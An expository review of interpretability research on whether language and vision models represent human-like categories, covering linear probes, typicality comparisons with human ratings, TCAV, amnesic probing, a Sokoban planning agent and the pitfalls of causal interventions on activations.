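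The strong claim that every feature a network uses is a direction has clear counterexamples. Researchers have found language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a spiral. Some recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time, store a word's position in concentric layers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false", but describes linear directions as a useful approximation for some human concepts.

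The circle of days shows what can go wrong with each form of probe. A straight line can separate Saturday and Sunday from the other days because they are neighbours, but no straight line in the plane of the circle can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest. A kernel probe could easily separate those three, but that would show only that the model distinguishes the days. The grouping might be the analyst's own, based on something like the days of their yoga lessons.

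The weak version is just the claim that some features are directions. Lee and colleagues object that no counterexample can refute this, because its defenders can always reply that they didn't mean that feature. They want researchers to name the model, layer, feature and data, and to state how much error they will tolerate. They also want separate claims about whether a linear probe can read a feature and whether the model uses it.

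Whether a linear probe succeeds can depend on which feature it is trained to detect. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white pieces were only 62% to 75% accurate, which suggested a nonlinear representation. But when researchers trained the same kind of probe to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's, accuracy rose to 99% in the fourth layer. The network apparently represented pieces relative to the player whose turn it was. An analyst using a more flexible probe might have classified black and white pieces accurately without noticing that the network used different categories.

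The theory also doesn't fully match the experiments. Lee and colleagues note that the main mathematical arguments concern the last layer, while experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. How often a fact appears in the training data also seems to matter. In two language models, a linear map could take a country to its capital, but not a company to its chief executive, and the linear relations tended to be those whose terms often appeared together in the training text.

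A feature can also have a direction and still be hard to read with a linear probe, because other features share the same units and interfere with it. A probe's failure therefore doesn't show that a concept lacks a direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation (having a direction) from linear accessibility (being readable by a linear probe), and proves that a layer can satisfy both and still store exponentially many features relative to its number of units. So the number of concepts a model needs is not an objection to the linear representation hypothesis.

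### Categories that depend on a theory

A linear probe and a kernel probe both classify an input by its position in activation space. On the theory-based account, a category also depends on relations between concepts, such as how an animal's parents relate to its kind. Suppose a language model is given Keil's story about the raccoon that doctors disguise as a skunk, and a probe for "raccoon" still gives a positive result at the end. The model may be classifying the animal by its origin, or it may only be responding to the word "raccoon" in the story.

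More probes wouldn't settle this. If one probe can read "has raccoon parents" and another can read "is a raccoon", the model represents both facts in some form, but how it classifies the animal might not depend on the animal's parents. The relations that the attention-head probe of Pimentel and colleagues reads are grammatical ones between words in a sentence. To test for a theory of animals, an analyst would have to change what the model represents about the raccoon's parents and check whether the model then classifies the raccoon differently.

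## Whether models grade category members as people do

People consider robins more typical birds than penguins, and they generalise more readily to all birds from robins than from penguins. If a model's category "bird" is anything like people's, the model should also grade birds by typicality. An analyst can also check a probe by comparing the probe's grading with people's and with the model's own behaviour.

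### Why a network should have typicality

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) showed how typicality can arise from learning alone in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. They studied a network that receives an item, such as a canary, and learns to predict its features, such as whether it can fly. The network has one hidden layer and is linear, meaning each layer only computes weighted sums of the numbers in the layer before. This simplicity let them solve the equations for its learning exactly.

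Such a network learns a set of axes. One axis might separate animals from plants, and another birds from fish. Each item i has a position v_i on an axis, and Saxe and colleagues define this position as the item's typicality. Each feature m has a weight u_m on the same axis, and together these weights form the category's prototype. Typicality and prototype determine each other:

v_i = (1/k) Σ_m u_m o_im

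u_m = (1/k) Σ_i v_i o_im

Here o_im is the value of feature m for item i, and k is larger for axes that explain more of the data. An item is typical if it has the features with the largest weights, and the prototype is an average of the items' features, weighted by typicality. These two definitions depend on each other, but a standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, finds both at once from the features alone, so nobody has to say beforehand which items are birds.

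Take four animals and three features, with 1 for having a feature and −1 for lacking it:

| Animal | Feathers | Beak | Flies | Typicality on the main axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Penguin | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.26 |
| Salmon | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.56 |
| Trout | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.56 |

The weights are 0.63 for feathers, 0.63 for a beak and 0.46 for flying, with k = 3.08. The robin's typicality is (0.63 + 0.63 + 0.46)/3.08 = 0.56, and the penguin's is (0.63 + 0.63 − 0.46)/3.08 = 0.26. The fish also contribute to the bird prototype, because the average covers all items. Their typicality and their values for feathers are both negative, so the product is positive.

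By this definition, the most typical birds lie at the end of the axis rather than in the middle of the other birds. An average of the robin and the penguin would have a typicality of 0.41, less than the robin's. People's ratings can follow the same pattern. The axis also contributes more to the network's predictions for typical items, which could explain why people answer questions about typical items faster and more accurately.

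Not every category gets an axis. For separate categories hidden among irrelevant items and features, Saxe and colleagues found that the network learns a category only if its coherence C is above 1:

C = SNR × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f)

The category has K_o of the N_o items and K_f of the N_f features, and SNR measures how much more often those features occur inside the category than outside it. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 features has a coherence of 1.26, which is high enough for the network to learn it. A category of 30 items and 30 features has a coherence of 0.71, which is too low.

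Saxe and colleagues contrast dogs, a coherent category, with things that are red and cannot swim. An analyst could collect thirty pictures of red things that cannot swim and train a probe on them. The probe would score some pictures higher than others even if the network had no axis for the category.

The theory doesn't imply that a network will grade typicality as people do. Real networks aren't linear, and the axes depend on the features in the training data. A language model learns what people write about birds, which may differ from what they notice when they look at birds.

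### Typicality in the geometry of language models

The broadest comparison so far is *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025). Shani, Soffer and colleagues digitized the classic ratings by Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared them with the embeddings of more than 40 language models.

Shani and colleagues first checked whether the models group the items as people do. A clustering algorithm divided the embeddings into as many groups as there were human categories, without using the category labels. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. The average was about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger. In OLMo-7B, most of the agreement had appeared by training step 100,000 of 557,000.

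Even static embeddings, which enter the first layer, reportedly scored about 0.45 on average. This figure is doubtful because a table in the appendix lists no static score above 0.29.

Agreement on typicality was much weaker. Shani and colleagues measured how similar each item's embedding was to that of its category, for example "robin" to "bird", and correlated the result with human ratings. Most correlations were below 0.2, though a few models did better:

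| Static embeddings | Rosch (1973) | Rosch (1975) | McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| CLIP text encoder | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

Word2Vec, a method from 2013, gives each word one fixed list of numbers. CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions, and Shani and colleagues used only its text encoder. The layer that grouped items best often did worse on typicality. At that layer, the first correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.13 for CLIP and from 0.38 to −0.12 for BERT-large.

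Shani and colleagues conclude that language models capture the boundaries of human categories but lose much of their internal structure, because models compress information more aggressively than people do. To support this, they add the number of bits needed to identify an item's group to the average squared distance of items from their group's centre. They count a lower total as more efficient, and the models' clusters had lower totals than the human categories.

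This comparison is close to unfair because the clustering algorithm works on the model's own embeddings and chooses groups that keep those distances small. People formed their categories without reference to any embedding, so human categories could hardly do better than the algorithm's. The low correlations with typicality are stronger evidence that people and models differ than the compression scores are.

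Xu, Zhang and colleagues found a much closer match using a different method in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025). They gave Llama 3 70B example definitions, each followed by the right word, and then a definition of the concept being tested, without its name. They recorded the activations as the model was about to produce the word. A definition avoids the ambiguity of a word like "bat", and the model has to infer the concept from it.

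Xu and colleagues sorted 962 concepts into 23 categories, such as animals and food. A prototype rule assigned each concept to the category with the nearest average, calculated without that concept. This gave the right category 90.6% of the time, compared with 77.9% for FastText, an older kind of word embedding. An exemplar rule based on the nearest neighbour was right 87.5% of the time. The small gap between the two rules is weak evidence of which one the model uses, if it uses either, because the researchers applied both rules from outside the model.

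These results don't contradict the low typicality correlations, because sorting tests whether categories are far enough apart, while typicality concerns the order of members within each category. A penguin is sorted correctly if it is closer to the average animal than to the average food or vehicle, even if the model treats it as being as typical an animal as a dog.

Xu and colleagues tested something closer to typicality, the ranking of category members on single features. To rank animals by size, for example, they subtracted the activations for a very small animal from those for a very large one and measured where other animals fell along the resulting direction. Across 52 combinations of category and feature, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.82. A model could still differ from people in how it orders birds by typicality, even if it placed them correctly by size, speed and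 danger, because it could weight those features differently.

The model may also lack some of the features that people use. When people picked the odd one out of three objects, the model's activations predicted their choice 52.4% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, and disagreement between people limits the best possible score to about 68%. The predictions failed most often when people had relied mainly on colour or texture, which appear in a text model's training data only as descriptions.

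### Asking models for their judgments

Researchers can also study a model's outputs rather than its activations. An early study, *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2021), measured the probability that models assigned to "bird" after "A robin is a", and did the same for 565 items from Rosch's categories. These probabilities correlated with people's typicality ratings at between 0.24 and 0.41. A program that only counted sequences of up to five words did nearly as well as some of the smaller models, so part of the agreement may just reflect common phrases.

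In a second test, on inference, Misra and colleagues gave the models the statement that robins "can dax", an invented ability, and measured the probability the models then assigned to the statement that all birds can dax. But the models also tended to repeat the new phrase about unrelated categories, so the researchers had to subtract this tendency from the scores. The remaining agreement with human typicality was again modest.

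Results from a single model can also mislead. Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*, repeated the first test with groups of 50 variants of each model, made by switching off random units. The overall correlations were lower than for the unaltered models.

Roberts and colleagues also measured how much the variants disagreed with one another, as a sign of uncertainty. Variants of models that fill in missing words, such as BERT, disagreed more about atypical items. Variants of models that predict the next word, such as GPT-2, disagreed more about typical ones. Roberts and colleagues speculate that people seldom bother to write that a sparrow is a bird, so training a model to continue text does little to make it predict that sentence. A model's confidence in a sentence may therefore partly reflect whether people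 would write it.

More recent models can simply rate typicality on request, as the participants in Rosch's studies did. Le Mens, Kovács and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering the Semantics of Concepts Using GPT-4*, compared several methods on the same 1,000 descriptions of books, half of them mysteries. About ten people had rated how typical each book was of the mystery genre. The correlations with the average human rating were as follows:

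| Method | All books | Mysteries only |
|---|---|---|
| Asking GPT-4 for a rating | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Asking GPT-3.5 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Asking a version of GPT-3 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| BERT after training as a genre classifier | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Similarity to a prototype, OpenAI text embeddings | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Similarity to a prototype, BERT without that training | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The first column overstates how well every successful method captures typicality, because a model can get much of the way to 0.90 just by telling mysteries from other books. The second column is a better test of typicality, and GPT-4 still did well there. Le Mens and colleagues also asked GPT-4 how typical tweets by members of the US Congress were of each party. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.85 for the Democrats and 0.78 for the Republicans. The tweets were posted after GPT-4's training data ended, so it could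 not have memorized them.

In *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*, Gupta, Haarer and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to rate how typical items were of eight categories in five languages, then compared the ratings with how often people named each item when listing members of the category. The average correlation was 0.74 in French, 0.69 in English, 0.46 in German, 0.44 in Spanish and 0.17 in Portuguese. The Portuguese lists came from children, which may partly explain the low correlation there. The instructions also explained typicality, using a robin and a penguin as examples, and so indicated what kind of answer the experimenters wanted.

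Good agreement on familiar categories doesn't extend to narrower ones. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) collected the kinds that Italian speakers name for 187 everyday categories, such as dog and hammer. Open models agreed poorly with people on these kinds, and only 82% of the expressions the best model produced occur in a large collection of Italian texts.

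### Vision models

Fewer studies examine typicality in vision models. *Introducing the structural bases of typicality effects in deep learning* (Vidal Pino, 2021) proposed a way to calculate a prototype for each category that an image network has learned and to grade images by it. This measures how typical an image is for the network, but it produces a grading whether or not people would agree with it.

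Vemuri and colleagues compared models directly with people in 2024, using human data on 27 categories. According to Pedrotti and colleagues, text models matched people better than vision models did. Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, read the literature as showing stronger typicality effects in models that combine pictures and text than in models that use only one. The relatively good static correlations for CLIP's text encoder are consistent with this reading, though they come from only two versions of one kind of model.

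Sawyer and colleagues studied a related question, how specifically models name things. People usually call a dog "a dog", and seldom "an animal" or "a dachshund". Two vision-language models used the everyday name for 60% and 52% of 28,250 pictures. They used it somewhat less often when told to answer as experts, and human experts also use it less often. But a model can call every dog "a dog" without treating some dogs as more typical than others.

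Two networks can even disagree about which member is the most central. Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026), in *What Makes a Good Example?*, used pictures of imaginary creatures that change gradually from one form (0) to another (1). The creature with the highest average similarity to the rest was at 0.5 for a ResNet, an older design that builds up an image from local patches, and at 0.38 for a vision transformer. Both networks had learned from the same photographs (ImageNet), so the disagreement probably came from the difference in design.

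### Why the methods disagree

Correlations with human typicality thus range from about zero to 0.9. One reason is that a category's average may be the wrong reference point. In the small example with the robin and the penguin, the average bird has feathers, a beak and a value of 0 for flying. The robin and the penguin are the same distance from this average and have the same cosine similarity to it, so a measure based on either would rate them equally typical. On the network's axis, however, the robin's typicality is more than twice the penguin's.

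It is also not quite clear what Shani and colleagues compared each item with. In their main text they describe similarity to the category's name, but in their table captions they describe similarity to the centre of a group of items. If they used the name, the result also depends on how people use a word such as "bird" in sentences, which has little to do with robins being more typical birds than penguins.

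Combining categories can also hide agreement. Misra and colleagues calculated one correlation over all ten categories, and the significance levels in Shani and colleagues' tables suggest that they did the same. Suppose a model places every sport closer to "sport" than it places any tool to "tool", and the scores for all ten categories are separated in this way, with no overlap. If the categories were equal in size, the overall rank correlation would be only about 1/10, even if the model ordered the members of each category exactly as people do. In practice the scores overlap, so the effect is smaller. Gupta and colleagues avoided it by calculating a correlation for each category and averaging the results, which may account for part of their better results.

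The information may also be present in the model even if a simple distance doesn't capture it. The results for BERT in the table of books suggest this, because similarity to a prototype scored 0.07 before any training on genres, while a classifier built on the same model scored 0.87. But the classifier was trained on about 680,000 descriptions, so it may have learned the genre from them. The same uncertainty arises when a flexible probe succeeds where a linear one fails.

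Finally, asking for a rating tests something different from measuring distances. A person who has never seen snow may know that skiing is a typical winter sport, because other people treat it as one. GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of text about what people consider typical, so its ratings may reflect what it learned about people's categories. They don't show that GPT-4 grades books or birds this way when nobody has asked it to.

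### Comparing people, probe and model

A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of activations, so it is graded for any category, even one an analyst made up from random pictures. Graded scores alone are therefore no more informative than people's graded ratings of odd numbers. Comparing the probe's ranking with one from another source could be informative.

An analyst could rank the same birds by people's typicality ratings, by the probe's scores, and by the model's own behaviour. For the last ranking, the analyst might tell the model a new fact about each bird and measure how readily it extends the fact to all birds. The interpretations below come from reasoning about what such a comparison would show, not from an experiment.

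Suppose people rank a robin first, a chicken second and a penguin third. The other two rankings, invented for illustration, could come out like this:

| Order by probe score | Order by the model's inferences | What this would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| robin, chicken, penguin | robin, chicken, penguin | The probe tracks a category that the model has and grades much as people do |
| chicken, penguin, robin | chicken, penguin, robin | The probe tracks a category that the model has, but "bird" may be a poor name for it |
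| robin, chicken, penguin | chicken, penguin, robin | The probe's grading may come from the analyst's examples |
| chicken, penguin, robin | robin, chicken, penguin | The model may have a human-like category that the probe has missed |

When all three rankings agree, the analyst still has to rule out a common cause. If robins were the birds mentioned most often in speech and writing, familiarity alone could explain all three rankings. Choosing birds that are about equally familiar would help rule this out.

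It would be especially interesting if the probe and the model ranked birds the same way but people ranked them differently, because the analyst could not have introduced that ranking by choosing examples that people find typical. It would be a reason to look at the highest-scoring birds and find a better name for the concept. A probe that agrees with people but not with the model is suspect, because an analyst who trains it on robins and sparrows will probably get high scores for robins, whatever the model does with them.

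If the model's inferences show a human-like order that the probe misses, the analyst may have chosen the wrong layer or form of probe, or the probe may rely on a spurious correlate. If no two rankings agree, the measurements may be too noisy. Three birds have only six possible orders, so two rankings will match by chance one time in six. A real test would need dozens of birds, such as the 54 that Rosch used, and a correlation for each pair of rankings.

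The choice of which behaviour to measure also matters. Asking the model for ratings would mostly test what it knows about people. Its confidence that a robin is a bird may depend on whether people write such sentences, as the results of Roberts and colleagues suggest. Testing the model's inferences about invented properties seems best, provided the analyst corrects for mere repetition, as Misra and colleagues did.

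For many image networks, however, the third ranking doesn't exist. A classifier with an output for "zebra" but none for "striped" can produce neither a confidence score for whether something is striped nor a conclusion about striped things in general. Kim and colleagues introduced concept vectors for these networks.

### When the examples are mostly typical

An analyst who types "bird" into a search engine may get mainly songbirds. Suppose a layer has one unit for feathers and one for flying, and these positive examples all have activations (1, 1), while the negatives average (0, 0). A probe that compares averages then has the direction (1, 1), and its boundary is at a score of 1. A penguin, at (1, 0), and a bat, at (0, 1), both score 1, so the probe doesn't separate the bird from the bat.

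If penguins replace half of the songbirds, the positive average becomes (1, 0.5). The direction is also (1, 0.5), since the negatives still average zero, and the boundary moves to 0.625. A robin scores 1.5, a penguin 1 and a bat 0.5, so the probe gets all three right. The network and the quality of its information about feathers are the same in both cases. An analyst who used only typical examples might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't treat penguins as birds.

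Typical members of a category share many features, as Rosch and Mervis found with vehicles, and a probe can use any of these features in place of the concept. If the example pictures are songbirds, the probe's accuracy on new pictures of songbirds would not reveal this problem.

People may not choose mainly typical examples, however. Qiu and colleagues asked 24 adults to pick one, two or three of their imaginary creatures to teach someone else the category. When people could pick only one, they most often chose the creature in the middle (26.4% of trials), but they chose each of the two extremes in 12.5% of trials. When they picked two or three, they chose creatures farther from the middle than they would have by picking at random. The most common pair was the two extremes, and the most common set of three was the two extremes and the middle.

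This is a reason not to assume that example sets are always too typical. But the participants could see the whole range of creatures, which varied along a single dimension, and they knew they were teaching someone. An analyst who wants pictures of birds can't see the whole range. Penguins and ostriches are easy to remember, but all the ways in which "toxic" or "true" sentences can be unusual are much harder to think of. An analyst who downloads the first fifty search results also isn't choosing examples the way Qiu and colleagues' participants did.

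No published experiment appears to have trained concept probes on typical members of a category and tested them on atypical ones. The closest evidence comes from truth probes. A true negated statement, such as "Paris is not in Germany", is arguably an atypical truth, and probes trained on affirmative statements often failed on negated ones. But negation also changes the structure of a sentence, so we can't infer from this how well a probe for "bird" would work on penguins.

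An analyst could easily run such an experiment by taking a category with published typicality ratings, training one probe on the most typical members and another on members from the whole range, and testing both on the same new items. The atypical test items should be ones that nearly everyone accepts as members, such as penguins for the category of birds, because people disagree about borderline cases, such as whether bookends are furniture. The negatives should include things that resemble typical members, such as bats, since a probe could otherwise label every penguin a bird by labeling every animal a bird.

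## Whether the model uses the category

A probe could classify penguins and songbirds correctly and still detect something that plays no part in what the model does. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto. The map carries information about both the city's streets and the ink available where it was printed, but a driver uses only the information about the streets. Similarly, a probe can find information that the model uses or information that it doesn't, and neither high accuracy on new inputs nor a good result on a control task shows which kind it has found.

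### Criteria for representation

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) proposes three criteria for saying that a layer's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use this information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Harding presents these as elements that many philosophical theories share, rather than as a strict definition, and turns each into an experiment.

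The first experiment is ordinary probing. The information that activations h carry about a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations. Nobody can calculate H(Z | h) directly, but a probe's expected loss can't be lower than it. If half of all inputs have the property, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.3 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits.

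To test whether the model uses a property, the analyst changes the activations so that probes predict that property with less certainty, while their predictions of other properties barely change. If the model uses the information, its output should get worse "in an expected way". Suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If the model uses grammatical number, removing this information might bring both to 50%. A shift to 99% "was" and 1% "were" could also count as a worse output, but it would not be evidence that the model uses number, because the more likely verb is still singular.

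To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The analyst can test this by changing the activations until probes classify the word as a noun, then checking whether BERT is more likely to accept the sentence.

Freiesleben gives two simpler conditions. A part of a network represents a concept if it is active when the concept is present (coactivation) and if removing or changing it removes or changes the concept's effect on the prediction (functional role). A part that represents addition would be active whenever the network adds, and without it the network could no longer solve problems it used to solve.

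Yetman keeps Harding's conditions of information and use in slightly different forms but drops misrepresentation. Harding included it because errors in a representation should explain a system's failures. Yetman replies that a driver with a perfect map can get lost by holding it upside down, and that a map with only the highways right works for a driver who stays on the highways. Yetman is right that accuracy alone explains neither success nor failure, but Harding requires only that error be possible, and the map with the wrong side streets meets that condition.

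If an analyst's probe shows that a network's "snake" activations also respond to vines, the network may be mistaking vines for snakes, or its category may be "long, thin thing". Correcting the activations could improve the network's answers in both cases, so the analyst also has to find out what the network then infers about the vine.

Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a single task. A map of Toronto helps explain how a driver gets between any two places in the city, and a model's category should likewise help explain its behaviour in a range of tasks. A TCAV score concerns one class at a time, so even a high score for stripes in the zebra class is only a small part of the evidence Yetman would want.

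### Why a TCAV score is weaker than an intervention

An intervention changes a model's activations to test whether its behaviour changes as expected. A TCAV score comes close to this, since it measures how the output would respond to a small step along the CAV. But the step may be too small to show what the network depends on. Suppose the zebra logit is 3 × min(a, 1), where a is the activation for stripes, and every zebra has a = 2. A small step doesn't change the logit, so the TCAV score is 0. But setting a to 0 would lower the logit from 3 to 0, which shows that the network depends heavily on stripes.

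A small step can also raise the zebra logit without affecting the network's answer, for instance if it raises the horse logit even more. In an intervention, the rest of the network runs on the changed activations, so the analyst sees the resulting answer.

The other weakness is that a CAV may combine several features. If v is the sum of a stripes direction s and a grass direction g, then

S = ∇h · v = ∇h · s + ∇h · g

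If stripes contribute −0.1 and grass contributes 0.5, S is 0.4, and the analyst reports that stripes raise the zebra output when they actually lower it. An intervention that adds the same v to the activations would mislead the analyst in the same way. Interventions are stronger evidence only if the analyst also controls what else they change.

### Planning concepts in a Sokoban agent

In one well-documented case, analyst-defined concepts passed a test of this kind. Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets, and a careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game over 250 million moves. Its designers gave it no explicit model of the consequences of its moves, but it behaved as if it planned ahead.

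The researchers guessed that the agent would plan square by square, so they defined two concepts for each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either can also be "never". The researchers chose these concepts themselves but took the labels from the agent's later moves. Nobody had to judge which squares were good examples, so this method leaves less room for the analyst's own category than a folder of striped pictures does.

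The board has 8 × 8 squares, and each of the agent's three layers has 32 activations per square. A linear probe for one square needs only 32 weights for each of the five possible values, or 160. Bush and colleagues trained such probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. The probes did far better than probes trained on the board, so the agent had apparently computed information about its future moves that a linear probe could not extract from the board.

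To test for use, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's "never" vector to the squares on the short route, and a direction vector to a square at the start of the long one. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. In half of the levels the routes were for the agent itself, and in the other half they were for a box. For comparison, the researchers repeated the test with random vectors of similar length:

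| Layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the probes also decode a new plan from the agent's activations after the intervention. The researchers had marked only the start of the long route, so the agent must have filled in the rest. This is good evidence that the agent uses something close to the two concepts.

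But the random vectors did surprisingly well. Their success rates on the agent's route had a standard deviation of 33 to 38 percentage points over five sets of vectors, so some sets must have worked much of the time. The researchers also made the 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting only 25 designs. And "never" may be an imprecise name for what its vector does, because the agent would take the same detour if the vector made it treat a square as blocked, as if by a wall. The direction vectors are harder to explain this way, but the main results combine both changes.

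### Readable information that the model doesn't need

An earlier experiment on BERT found that a property can be easy to read from the activations but matter very little to the model's predictions. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed a property from the activations and measured how well BERT could still predict words. They trained a linear probe for the property, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this on what was left until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

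BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any removal. In this first experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
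| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Removing part of speech did much more damage than removing random directions, so BERT's final step apparently relied on it. Removing phrase boundaries did no damage, even though a probe could find them fairly well. Across the study's six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much damage removal did, though six is too few to establish much.

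The results for grammatical relations are less clear than they look, because Elazar and colleagues removed these relations by deleting 738 directions from a layer with 768 units, which left very little information of any kind. When they made the task harder by hiding the word that BERT had to predict, accuracy was 4.67% whether they removed grammatical relations or random directions. By their own standard, this is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. Removing phrase boundaries in the harder task lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points, so phrase boundaries were not completely irrelevant. Elazar and colleagues changed only the activations that feed BERT's word prediction, and they suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries at an earlier stage.

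Repeated deletion also removes anything that helps predict the property, including its correlates. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, cite Harding's argument that the method therefore can't distinguish the intended property from its confounds. Elazar and colleagues had partly anticipated this problem. They gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its final step, and accuracy mostly recovered. But a model that receives the part of speech can probably reconstruct some of its correlates. Later work such as *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) changed what the activations encoded instead of only removing it. This allows a more specific prediction, that the output should change in a particular direction and not just get worse.

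### Tracing where a probe's score comes from

A correlate is easier to rule out if the analyst knows what produces a probe's score. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced the scores of four probes back through two small language models. They replaced parts of each model with sparse features, much like those of a sparse autoencoder. A feature with strength f and direction d directly adds f(θ · d) to the score of a probe with direction θ. For example, a feature with a strength of 4 and a dot product of 0.5 adds 2. The researchers could then look for the earlier features that had activated that one.

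Some features were a poor match for the names of their probes. One of the most informative features for the truthfulness probe responded to names of cities and countries, and many of the false statements in the example set were about geography, such as "The Capital of France is Berlin". The most informative feature for the sentiment probe was about equally active for positive and negative film reviews, so it seems to have detected the kind of text rather than its sentiment. A feature for the multi-step reasoning probe responded to choices between two options, such as "formal or casual". The toxicity probe depended largely on insults and swear words, which are at least close to what people mean by toxic language.

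Palit and colleagues then tested the effects of removing features. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that mattered only to the toxicity probe cut the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Removing the features that mattered only to the next word changed that word every time and left the probe's score at 101.8. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the features that mattered only to the probe changed the next word in 25% of cases.

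Palit and colleagues conclude that a model's internal concepts and its output depend on separate mechanisms. Their selection of features partly guaranteed this result, because the first group contained only features that their method had not linked to the next word. Features that mattered to both the probe and the output are more informative. Removing these features cut the toxicity score to 36.5 and changed the next word in 38% of cases. For truthfulness, removing them changed the next word in 67% of cases. So the models may well use part of what these probes detect. The next word is also a narrow test, because recognizing an insult could affect the tone of a whole reply without changing its first word.

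### Interventions that succeed for the wrong reason

Adding a vector for "stripes and grass" may raise a network's zebra output even if stripes have no effect. Harding's main safeguard is to train probes for other properties, such as grass, and accept an intervention only if those probes' outputs hardly change. The analyst can also compare any remaining change with the effect of random changes of the same size, or use inputs in which stripes and grass don't occur together, such as zebras on sand.

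Nobody can check every other property, and some of them may be hard to express in human terms. Harding suggests keeping the change as small as possible to limit its effects on properties the analyst hasn't considered. If no intervention can separate two properties, Harding allows that there may be no fact about which one the activations represent. The network that was shown red only on triangles, and triangles only in red, could be an example.

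An intervention can also put a model into a state it never reaches on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a class whose activations fill a circle. Suppose the circle has a radius of 1 and is centred at (0, 0), so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both belong to the class. An analyst who combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gets (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is about 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues found that three common intervention methods all moved activations away from their natural range.

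Moving activations away from their natural values is harmless if later layers ignore the direction of the change. It is misleading if it activates a hidden pathway. For example, a network might have a unit that adds max(0, x − 10) to the zebra output, while x never exceeds 3 for real pictures. An intervention that raises x to 15 adds 5 to the output and seems to confirm the analyst's hypothesis, but the network never uses this unit to recognize zebras in real pictures. Grant and colleagues propose a training penalty that keeps changed activations close to natural ones. They call this an initial solution because it reduces both harmless and misleading changes.

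In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to create a test with known answers. The pathways were inactive on every test sentence, so the models behaved as before. After each intervention, they switched the planted pathways off. If the expected answer disappeared, the intervention had worked for the wrong reason, because it depended on pathways the model did not otherwise use on those sentences.

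Distance from natural activations was a poor warning sign. In a task about "he" and "she", two common distance measures had an AUC of 0.21 to 0.46 at detecting successes of the wrong kind, which is worse than guessing. The misleading interventions tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones, so keeping a change small does not guarantee that its success is genuine.

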